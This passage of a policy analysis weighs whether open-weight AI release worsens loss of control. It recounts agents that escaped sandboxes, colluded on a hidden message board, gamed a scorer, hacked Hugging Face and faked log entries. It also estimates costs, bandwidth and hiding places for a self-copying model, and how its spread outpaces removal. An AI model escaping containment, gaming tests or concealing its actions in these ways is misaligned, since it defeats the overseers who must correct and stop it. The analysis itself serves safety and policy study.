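The long attacks are the most relevant of these tests to premise 5, because they require a model to keep working towards a goal through many steps. One was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

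AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get equally good open ones. Kokotajlo's reply to Dickson depended on this advantage, which will shrink if the lag keeps shrinking.

### Eight chips and 744 gigabytes

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to AINews' *GLM-5.2* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the model's working memory. CAISI ran the model at one byte per weight, partly on H200s.

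The weights can be sent to another machine within a day over an ordinary connection. The file is 744 gigabytes, or 5,952 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, a good office connection, sending it takes about 1.7 hours, and at a tenth of that speed it takes about 17 hours. Bandwidth therefore slows an escaping agent but doesn't stop it, and getting a machine to receive the weights is harder.

Few people own such a machine. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s, a slightly older chip, at $5 to $8 an hour. At the same rate per chip, eight would cost $20 to $32 an hour, or roughly $175,000 to $280,000 a year, and H200s generally cost more. A company, a university or a rich criminal group could afford this. Our clinic could rent the server for an afternoon. An agent with no lawful income would have to find the money every month or use somebody else's server. The server's owner would then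 have good reason to wonder why it was busy.

The servers are also fairly easy to find in principle. Most are in data centres, whose operators keep customer records and pay for the electricity. The eight chips alone can draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles running continuously. A cloud company can switch off a machine that nobody has paid for without knowing which model it runs. Controls on chip sales could further narrow the list of possible owners.

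In practice, someone has to suspect a machine before checking it. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because of the resources it needs. The article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. That is true of a hospital or a law firm, but Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine where people work on AI, which is also where the suitable chips are. And if the new machine downloads a public model directly, no large file has to leave the original machine.

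Smaller models are much harder to find. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 27 gigabytes, so it fits on an expensive gaming graphics card and can be sent in under four minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost $55 each according to 量子位. They set this up by hand. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an agent would need about a month to write a million tokens, which a long task can easily use up.

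Such a system would have no central point to switch off, but it would also be weak. 量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that two million devices of this kind, about as many as one criminal network controlled at its peak, would together match the computing power of 40 H100s. For now, a derivative that is easy to hide is usually too weak or too slow to resist a determined response. One that might be strong enough needs hardware that somebody will probably notice is missing.

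### Spreading faster than people can remove it

How long a self-copying system survives depends on two rates. Suppose each copy makes a new working copy every *τ* days on average, and people find and remove a copy after *L* days on average. Each copy then leaves behind

*R* = *L* / *τ*

successors before it disappears. If *R* is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow. If it is below 1, they die out eventually, even though nobody ever catches all of them at once.

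*R* depends heavily on how quickly each copy finds another vulnerable server with the right chips. Air and colleagues supplied such servers in their experiment, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. A 2024 industry report put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at 10 days. If every copy found a new server immediately and made one new copy an hour, *R* would be 240. If finding a server took a month, *R* would be about a third, and the system would die out.

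Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a system on household devices to double in days. If the doubling time were three days without any removals, *τ* would be 3 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 4.3 days. People would have to remove the average copy sooner than that to make the population shrink. Hardly anyone monitors a TV box, so removing copies that quickly could be difficult even though the system would be slow.

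Both rates would change once people noticed. Owners would patch the weakness that let the system in, and internet providers could block its traffic. Guan and colleagues argue that patching works less well against their worm than against older worms, which carry a fixed set of attacks, because its model can look for another way in. Three of the weaknesses the worm exploited became public only after the model was trained, and it used them by reading the published warnings. Defenders can read the same warnings and use stronger models to act on them.

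Ordinary computer worms have circulated for years while people kept using the internet, so a system that survived for months would not by itself amount to loss of control. No test has come close to showing a system that people could stop only with enormous expense or disruption, and none of these experiments included people actively trying to remove the system. The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 5, in which open-weight agents can copy themselves across poorly defended machines with suitable hardware.

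### Abilities that arrive after release

Testing a model before release can't permanently settle premise 5. The premise depends on the most that anyone can get the model to do, by any method including further training, while copies remain in use. A test on release day measures, at best, what the methods known that day can achieve. The published weights stay the same, but people find new methods and seldom forget those that work, so the most they can get the model to do tends to rise.

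A measurement of a model's abilities at release may be too low. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Outsiders can apply many of these techniques to published weights, as they did when they turned Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model.

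Two of the Qwen models in Air and colleagues' experiment suggest that training can make a model much more capable without making it larger. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took full control of the target in 36 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of weights and runs on the same single chip, took control in 81 per cent of runs and produced a working copy in 13 per cent. The comparison shows that size alone doesn't determine a model's ability, though Alibaba made both models, so it isn't an example of outsiders improving a released one.

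A model can sometimes perform better without being retrained. Guan and colleagues note that earlier evaluations had dismissed models that run on a single chip as too weak for this kind of attack. They attribute their different result to their guiding program, which supplied technical facts that the model had not memorised. 量子位 reports that in the Anthropic experiments, notes passed from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate for installing a model from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent.

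However, improving an old model may take more work than downloading a better new one, so the risk from any one release probably peaks within a few years. Defenders also learn new methods.

Hardware is a firmer limit than a test score, but people can reduce the hardware a model needs by compressing it. At four bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would take up 372 gigabytes, and three H200s could hold it with 51 gigabytes to spare. A developer that tests the full-size model and concludes that only large organisations can run it may be wrong within a week of release, as the compressed copies of GLM-5.3 showed.

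## Whether closed development is any safer

Dangerous derivatives count against publication only if the world would have been safer with the model kept closed (premise 6). But the developer of a closed model still tests it, uses it for research and sells access to it, and any of these can go wrong. The best-documented runaway agents so far ran on closed models inside OpenAI in July 2026.

### What marginal risk compares

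Marginal risk, the difference a release makes to the chance of loss of control, depends on what happens both inside and outside the leading laboratories. Let *a* be the chance, over some period, that AI systems running inside the leading laboratories bring about loss of control. Let *b* be the chance that copies outside the laboratories do so if the developer publishes the weights, and *k* the chance that customers or thieves do so if it doesn't. If these are independent, the total risk is

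1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) with publication, and
1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*) without it.

The difference is (1 − *a*)(*b* − *k*), or roughly *b* − *k* when *a* is small. The danger inside the laboratories then barely affects the difference, because it exists whether or not weights are published. An accident at a closed laboratory is therefore a reason to raise one's estimate of *a*, but it doesn't show that publishing weights adds no danger.

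This changes if publication affects *a*. Suppose *a* is 1 per cent, *b* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1. Publishing then adds about 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. But if outsiders who studied the weights taught the laboratories enough to reduce *a* to 0.75 per cent, publishing would lower the total by about 0.05 points. These numbers are invented, but a modest proportional reduction in a large risk can outweigh a big proportional increase in a small one. Publication could also raise *a*, for example if competition from open models made the laboratories hurry.

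The best evidence would compare how often agents running on open and closed models of equal ability exceed their permissions, how long it takes somebody to notice, and how long it then takes to stop them. Nobody has these figures for open models. A single case could still be some evidence that open models are riskier, such as a runaway agent that kept going because no provider could cut it off. It would be evidence against this if people ran very capable open models for a long time, watched them closely enough to notice runaways, and found no more than with closed models.

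### The case for leaving loss of control out

Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, and a sceptic can defend that choice well, because nearly all the serious runaways reported in 2026 involved closed models. Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that several Claude models broke into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, starting as early as April, and that one tried to access money without permission. The runaways in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, 19 events by OpenAI's count, also involved closed models. Kimi K3's escape from a test environment is an exception, but it was much milder.

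There are good reasons to expect this pattern. The leading laboratories have the strongest models and run them in very large numbers, often with safeguards off to measure what the models can do. Hardly anyone who downloads a model works on that scale. If research on open models also makes the laboratories safer, publishing weights could reduce the overall risk of losing control.

Tse and colleagues borrow a set of "red lines", outcomes so bad that a developer should suspend a release. Loss of control is among them, but they see no good evidence that openness makes it worse. Yet they warn that harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards, and they recommend stricter thresholds for open models because the developer can't control how people use them. It is hard to see why that reasoning should apply to hacking and biological weapons but not to agents that exceed their instructions.

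Z.AI has an interest in the claim about evidence because it publishes weights, but that doesn't make the claim false. A lack of evidence is more reassuring if somebody would probably have found it had the risk been real. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that open release makes runaways more common. If there was a 90 per cent chance that somebody would have found evidence of a real effect by now, hearing of none should lower our estimate to about 9 per cent. If that chance was only 20 per cent, our estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent.

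The second figure is probably closer, because incidents are found where people keep records. Anthropic found its break-ins months later, when the news from OpenAI prompted it to check its records. An operator who runs a derivative without logs has no records to check. Open models capable of causing serious incidents are also very recent. The lack of evidence therefore does little to show that there is no risk, though it does rule out frequent, conspicuous disasters.

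### How 1,200 isolated agents found one another

The July incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sealed environments without internet access and meant to keep them apart. It let them install software through Artifactory, which it hosted itself. OpenAI also turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models to hack.

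The two main accounts of what happened next are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which has a longer technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second, by two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, analysed the records of about 1,300 agents.

The behaviour first appeared in training. According to OpenAI, an agent working on a spreadsheet task on 8 May couldn't reach the files it needed. It tried to get online through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found the note and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. OpenAI later discovered that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent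 that had to recreate a hidden program broke in to copy it and received a high score.

In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

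Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and on 11 July most of the agents on the board began attacking Hugging Face in search of clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

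The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. They went from a single compromised program to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. A few declined, and one described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued after another agent posted "GO".

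Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw to take over the machine running their test environment and move on to connected machines. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, used them to regain administrator access, and then took control of a cluster of research computers. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

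OpenAI excluded the events of 19 July from METR's investigation, so the description of them here relies on the company's own account. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, although they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

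### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had every one of the levers that a developer gives up by publishing weights. It still took a long time to use them:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
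| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone had taken over Artifactory | It repaired the service and resumed testing two days later |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It cut off the attackers without knowing who they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection the next day |

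Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could do a great deal to contain it. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July they had shut down the known work using that family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another saved version it had since found. Complete withdrawal took ten days from the first decisive alert, even on OpenAI's own machines, and would have been impossible for a published model.

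OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but it fits the other evidence. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and several people saw parts of what they were doing.

OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. The developer of a closed model can apply those protections for every customer. People who download weights have to supply their own, and Dickson's careless operator wouldn't. An unprotected derivative may therefore behave more like the model OpenAI tested without these protections than like ChatGPT.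 However, that test included hundreds of impossible hacking tasks, which most operators won't give their agents.

### The same agents without a security team

Suppose a small firm with no logs and no security staff had been running comparable agents on an open-weight model. Its owner could have ended the incident at any moment by closing the program or cancelling the rented servers, which takes no expertise. Any agents that depended on those servers would have stopped.

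Nothing would have prompted the owner to do it. OpenAI's security tools raised three alerts before OpenAI traced the attack, while the owner would have had none. Even if Hugging Face had reported the intrusion publicly, the owner would have had no records to compare with the report. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched stolen credentials, an account on an outside service and the name of OpenAI's server to confirm that they were investigating the same incident.

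The firm would also have struggled to clean up, because OpenAI's agents had stored tools and credentials on other companies' services, where these would have remained after the agents stopped. The second break-in on 19 July shows that agents running on another model can pick up what was left behind. Logs might not have been fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of the agents' records, although all the fakes they spotted were small experiments.

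On the other hand, the firm couldn't have caused an incident of this size. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. A small operator's runaway agents would probably do less damage but might last longer. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its servers a week before OpenAI knew who was responsible. A victim's ability to shut out an attacker doesn't depend on whether the attacker's model is open, unless the agents can keep coming back from new machines.

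### The model the defenders used

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorted security warnings. Its staff then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried using closed models for this through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

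To help investigate the attack, which closed models had carried out, the staff switched to GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model. They ran the model on their own machines, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

The programmer Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar point about Kimi K3, which he said had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

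The defenders needed a good model that would process their logs, and an open model that had been public for a month was good enough. A closed provider could also have helped by checking who they were and relaxing its filters. The episode is strong evidence against withdrawing the open models that defenders already use, but much weaker evidence for publishing models as capable as the one that attacked.

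### Will the laboratories give the world time?

Many researchers worry less about open models because the most capable models are closed, so they expect the first signs of loss of control to appear in the laboratories developing those models. They think the world could then use the months before open models catch up to stop further releases or prepare for them. Dickson heard this view repeatedly from specialists in August 2024 and set it out in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*.

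The first half of this prediction has held up well. July's runaways came from a leading laboratory, and one of the outside investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last we get. Dickson's four replies are mostly about the second half.

Dickson first doubts that laboratories would report a serious problem. Even Anthropic's policy, which Dickson considered probably the strongest in early 2025, promised summaries only for models it had deployed. The model behind the July attack was internal. OpenAI disclosed its involvement within two days of the decisive alert and published far more detail in August. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so we don't know what OpenAI would have done otherwise. Collins (2026) alleges in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI was much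 slower to disclose another incident.

The second reply is that researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning, as reactions to the attack show. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, who wants an international effort to stop making models smarter. It also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who said that language models can also help defenders and that frightening stories suit a company trying to raise money.

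Dickson's third reply is that some developers would go on publishing weights whatever another laboratory found. Five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, though only after outside security partners had tested it. This shows that a disclosure by one laboratory doesn't stop all releases elsewhere, but it doesn't quite prove Dickson's point, since nobody had shown that GLM-5.3 could do what OpenAI's research model did.

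Dickson also points out that governments have not committed to stepping in when developers don't stop. The reaction in July came mainly from the companies. OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. MINT Research (2026) describes a statement across four rival laboratories about pacing AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Both measures concern how fast the leading companies develop AI, and neither would keep a capable open model off the internet.

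The warning period is also shorter than the capability lag suggests. If open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, one would match OpenAI's July models between November 2026 and February 2027. But almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the day OpenAI found that its agents were connected to the attack. A laboratory can use up a good part of the warning period before it knows of the danger.

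A commenter on Dickson's post gives a different reason to concentrate on the laboratories. The commenter argues that even if some people run dangerous AI without safeguards, the world is better off if the more powerful developers have theirs under control, because well-controlled models can defend against the others and compete with them for resources and research. This is a good answer to the objection that laboratory safety work does nothing about open models. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests that the defending model needn't even be the stronger one, since defenders own the machines and can lock attackers out. But the argument assumes that the leading developers have their models under control, and OpenAI did not have its models under control in July.

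### What openness adds to oversight

Publishing weights lets outsiders study a model in ways that a paid service doesn't allow. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on the inner workings of models needs direct access to the weights. Much of the evidence on derivatives also depended on this access, including Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment appears late in training.

The July investigation shows how much harder this is with a closed model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model at all because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment or test a proposed fix on the same weights. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted outside investigators to have the same access and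 independence as plane crash investigators.

But most of what people learned about the incident came from messages, transcripts and training records. No one could have learned from the weights alone that training had rewarded cheating, or that staff had let a test continue after an alert. A developer can show such records to investigators without publishing the model, or publish the model and keep the records private. Openness about conduct seems more useful than open weights for preventing another incident like the one in July.

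Which models outsiders can study also matters. If a slightly older open model behaves like the newest one, researchers can learn most of what they need from it, so publishing the newest adds little. But if new kinds of misbehaviour appear only in the largest models, and Schreiber and Goldstein found some signs that they do, research on weaker models could miss them. That possibility strengthens the case for giving outside researchers access to the most capable models, though not necessarily for giving everyone access.

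The remaining benefit on Tse and colleagues' list is that open weights spread power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Sacks said the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly by revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. If two companies controlled all advanced AI, this would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, since somebody would be in charge. But everyone else would depend on those companies' judgment, including decisions like the one on-call staff made on 27 June. Open models let other people check the companies' work and defend themselves, but they also add more operators who could make the same mistake with nobody watching.

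### When closed weights don't stay closed

Keeping a model closed reduces risk only as long as its weights aren't leaked or stolen. Dickson expects the financial incentive to obtain closed weights to be much greater than it was in 2023, when Meta's early Llama weights leaked. Another commenter on the post cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that treats theft by major states as impossible to prevent reliably.

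The July incident gave some idea of how exposed a leading laboratory can be. The agents were looking for a test's scoring method but gained administrator control of a research cluster. A thief with similar agents and a specific target would be a serious threat. OpenAI has since moved the affected models to restricted storage, begun changing their encryption keys and tightened access to weights more generally.

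A government that steals a model will probably keep it secret and assign staff to run it, which adds one operator. If the thief instead posts the weights online, the result is much the same as open release. Let *q* be the chance of such a leak. If we ignore customers, *k* is about *q* times *b*, and keeping the model closed avoids a fraction 1 − *q* of the risk from outside copies. With a one in five chance of a leak, it would still avoid four-fifths. Imperfect security is therefore a poor reason to publish a dangerous model. The benefit of secrecy shrinks far more if a rival publishes an equally capable model.

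## Why companies keep releasing weights

Whether developers withhold their models' weights depends largely on what they would gain by publishing them. Some developers would gain a lot, as would many companies that don't make models.

### Who profits from free models

Nvidia sells the chips that run many of the largest models, and its head, Jensen Huang, is the best-known business supporter of open weights. Chips and models are complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other. As an invented example, suppose the clinic pays a closed provider $10 to turn a batch of recordings into notes, including $4 for hardware. A company that hosts an open model has no training costs to recover, so it charges $5, still including $4 for hardware. If the lower price leads the clinic to process three times as many recordings, its bill rises to $15, including $12 for hardware.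 Nvidia gains nothing if the clinic keeps the saving instead of processing more recordings.

In July 2026 Nvidia signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. The first signatories included Dell, which sells servers, and Microsoft, which rents them out. By early August, 235 companies had signed (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Many of them make money when people use more AI, whoever trained the model.

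Developers trying to catch up with the leaders have other reasons to publish. Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek would struggle to persuade a German manufacturer to send its documents to a server in China. If they publish the weights, the manufacturer can try the model on its own machines, and programmers elsewhere will adapt and compress it for free. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them. Alibaba, for example, has a cloud business. A challenger also gives up less revenue by publishing than a leader would, because a model that is months behind the best can't command a high price.

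Publishing a model can also hurt competitors, which can make a company want to publish before they do. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Sam Altman, the company's head, proposed releasing a small open model soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new companies to raise money. The email came out in a lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduces it.

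### What buyers and governments want

Buyers like open models because they are usually cheaper, let buyers keep private data on their own systems, and keep working if the supplier changes its prices or policies. Governments care most about this independence from the supplier. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, tracks countries' attempts to build their own AI models. It found that most projects that disclose a base model are fine-tuned versions of a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report explains that Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma because it wanted to own its adaptations and not pay for a model it could not inspect.

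In an earlier article, CNAS attributed much of this demand to fear that the US government might restrict access or use other countries' dependence as leverage. The fear is reasonable. US export controls took two of Anthropic's closed models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, which couldn't happen to a model that a ministry had already downloaded.

But the ministry still depends on a foreign company for the next model. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically only replaces one dependency with another. If Meta stopped publishing weights, a country that had built its public services on Llama could keep running its old model indefinitely, but the model would fall further behind each year. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* concerns this kind of situation.

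Countries now compete over open weights too. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open models. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that the rest of the world doesn't build on China's. A government that takes this view has a reason to encourage publication even if it also worries about humans losing control of AI.

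### Reasons to keep a model closed

Revenue is the obvious reason to withhold weights. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and businesses keep paying premium prices for its models. If it published their weights, any cloud company could sell the same models for little more than the cost of running them.

Publishing also makes copying easier. A competitor can distil a closed model by training on its answers, but the owner can look for suspicious accounts and close them. A competitor with the weights can collect as many answers as it likes, or build directly on the model.

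Releasing weights also carries a legal risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points to several US states that have tried to make developers of the most advanced models responsible for what other people do with them. A closed developer can show a court its filters and its list of suspended accounts, but an open developer can't supervise its users, so it has little power to reduce the risk.

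Safety is the reason companies most like to give for keeping weights closed, and it is hard to separate from their other reasons because they all favor the same decision. A company that keeps its best model closed because it fears the harm publication could do also keeps the income from that model. Its motives would be easier to judge if it kept a model closed when publishing it would have made more money.

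### Meta's change of course

Meta makes most of its money from advertising rather than from selling models. Advertising brought in $59.36 billion in one recent quarter, according to PPC Land. In 2024 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing Llama didn't undercut the company's revenue as it would a closed provider's, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. Meta also wanted open models so that it could "control our own destiny", as quoted in AI Frontiers, and avoid relying on a competitor's technology.

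By July 2025 Zuckerberg was saying that Meta had to be careful about what it opened, citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta also had a commercial reason to reconsider, because it was spending heavily to catch up with its competitors. In April 2026 it kept its new model, Muse Spark, proprietary, though Quartz reported that the company hoped to open later versions.

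It did so within months. In August, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, Zuckerberg published an essay that called the concentration of AI in too few hands the biggest risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and gave its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

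On 12 October, Meta announced its most capable models, the *Muse Wonder* (2026) series, and offered them through its own service. Three days later, it released the weights it had promised, announcing them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave this version extra safety training and a licence with limited commercial terms. Meta used to publish the weights of its best model, but it now publishes those of an older model and sells access to its newest.

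AI Frontiers described this arrangement in 2025 as an unspoken consensus among developers that the most capable models stay closed and open models trail behind them. OpenAI approved the release of its open gpt-oss model partly because it was weaker than the company's best. Alibaba may be moving the same way. In mid-November 2026 it launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026), though this is only one model and Alibaba could still release its weights later.

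An older model can still matter for loss of control. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. According to Meta, the whole model fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, a machine that reads 1,200 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 29 tokens a second, roughly 70 times the speed of the Android TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. The hardware needed to run such a model might once have drawn attention in a data centre, but it now fits under a desk. Apple also has a reason to like open models, because its computers can run them.

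### Five developers who might hold back

Suppose five developers are each able to publish a model that might be dangerous, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

To get the chance that at least one developer publishes down to 5 per cent, each would have to hold back with a probability of about 99 per cent. The chance rises with the number of developers. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven in China alone with capable open-weight systems, and if each of seven holds back with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance is 52 per cent. Ninety per cent is far too high for the models of 2026, since most of these companies publish routinely. It might be realistic for a future model that nearly everyone agreed was dangerous.

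Real developers don't decide independently. They watch one another, read the same research and answer to the same governments. How much this matters depends on the form it takes:

| How the five developers decide | Chance that at least one publishes | Average number that publish |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.5 |
| All follow the same signal, so all publish or none does | 10% | 0.5 |
| One publishes only if no other does | 50% | 0.5 |
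| Independently at first, but all publish once one has | 41% | 2 |
| Independently, but fear of being second cuts each one's chance of holding back to 80% | 67% | 1 |

If each of the five developers has a 10 per cent chance of releasing, the chance of at least one release is between 10 and 50 per cent, however their decisions are linked. The second row shows the value of coordination. If all five tied their decisions to the same test result, the chance of at least one release would fall from 41 to 10 per cent without any of them becoming more cautious on average.

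The last two rows look more like the industry's recent history. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) described how OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after DeepSeek set off a flood of Chinese open models. Altman's 2022 email is a clear example of wanting to move before somebody else does.

How much good a company does by holding back also depends on what other developers do. If each of the other four has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, there is a 66 per cent chance that none of them publishes, in which case the fifth company's restraint keeps such a model off the internet. If each is as likely to publish as not, that chance falls to 6 per cent, but the fifth company still gives up the users it would have won by publishing. A cautious company could reasonably conclude that it might as well publish, which gives the remaining ones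 even less reason to wait.

### Huang against Amodei

The argument over open weights became public in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that excellent open models should be used, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). He also wants strong closed models to exist alongside them (Open Magazine's *Why NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants AI to be more open*).

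The signatories of the July letter concede that a developer can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't see, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Its head, Dario Amodei, replied on its website that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

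Amodei proposed controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover alignment as well as hacking and biological weapons. Amodei mainly disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and expects attackers to benefit more in biology, because someone might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years.

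Both could be right about different threats. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack and finished in hours, and a software flaw can often be patched in a day. People can't be protected from a biological attack that quickly. A runaway agent that spreads by breaking into computers is more like a software attack, so the letter's argument has some merit for this part of the loss-of-control problem, provided that defenders act before the agent has spread.

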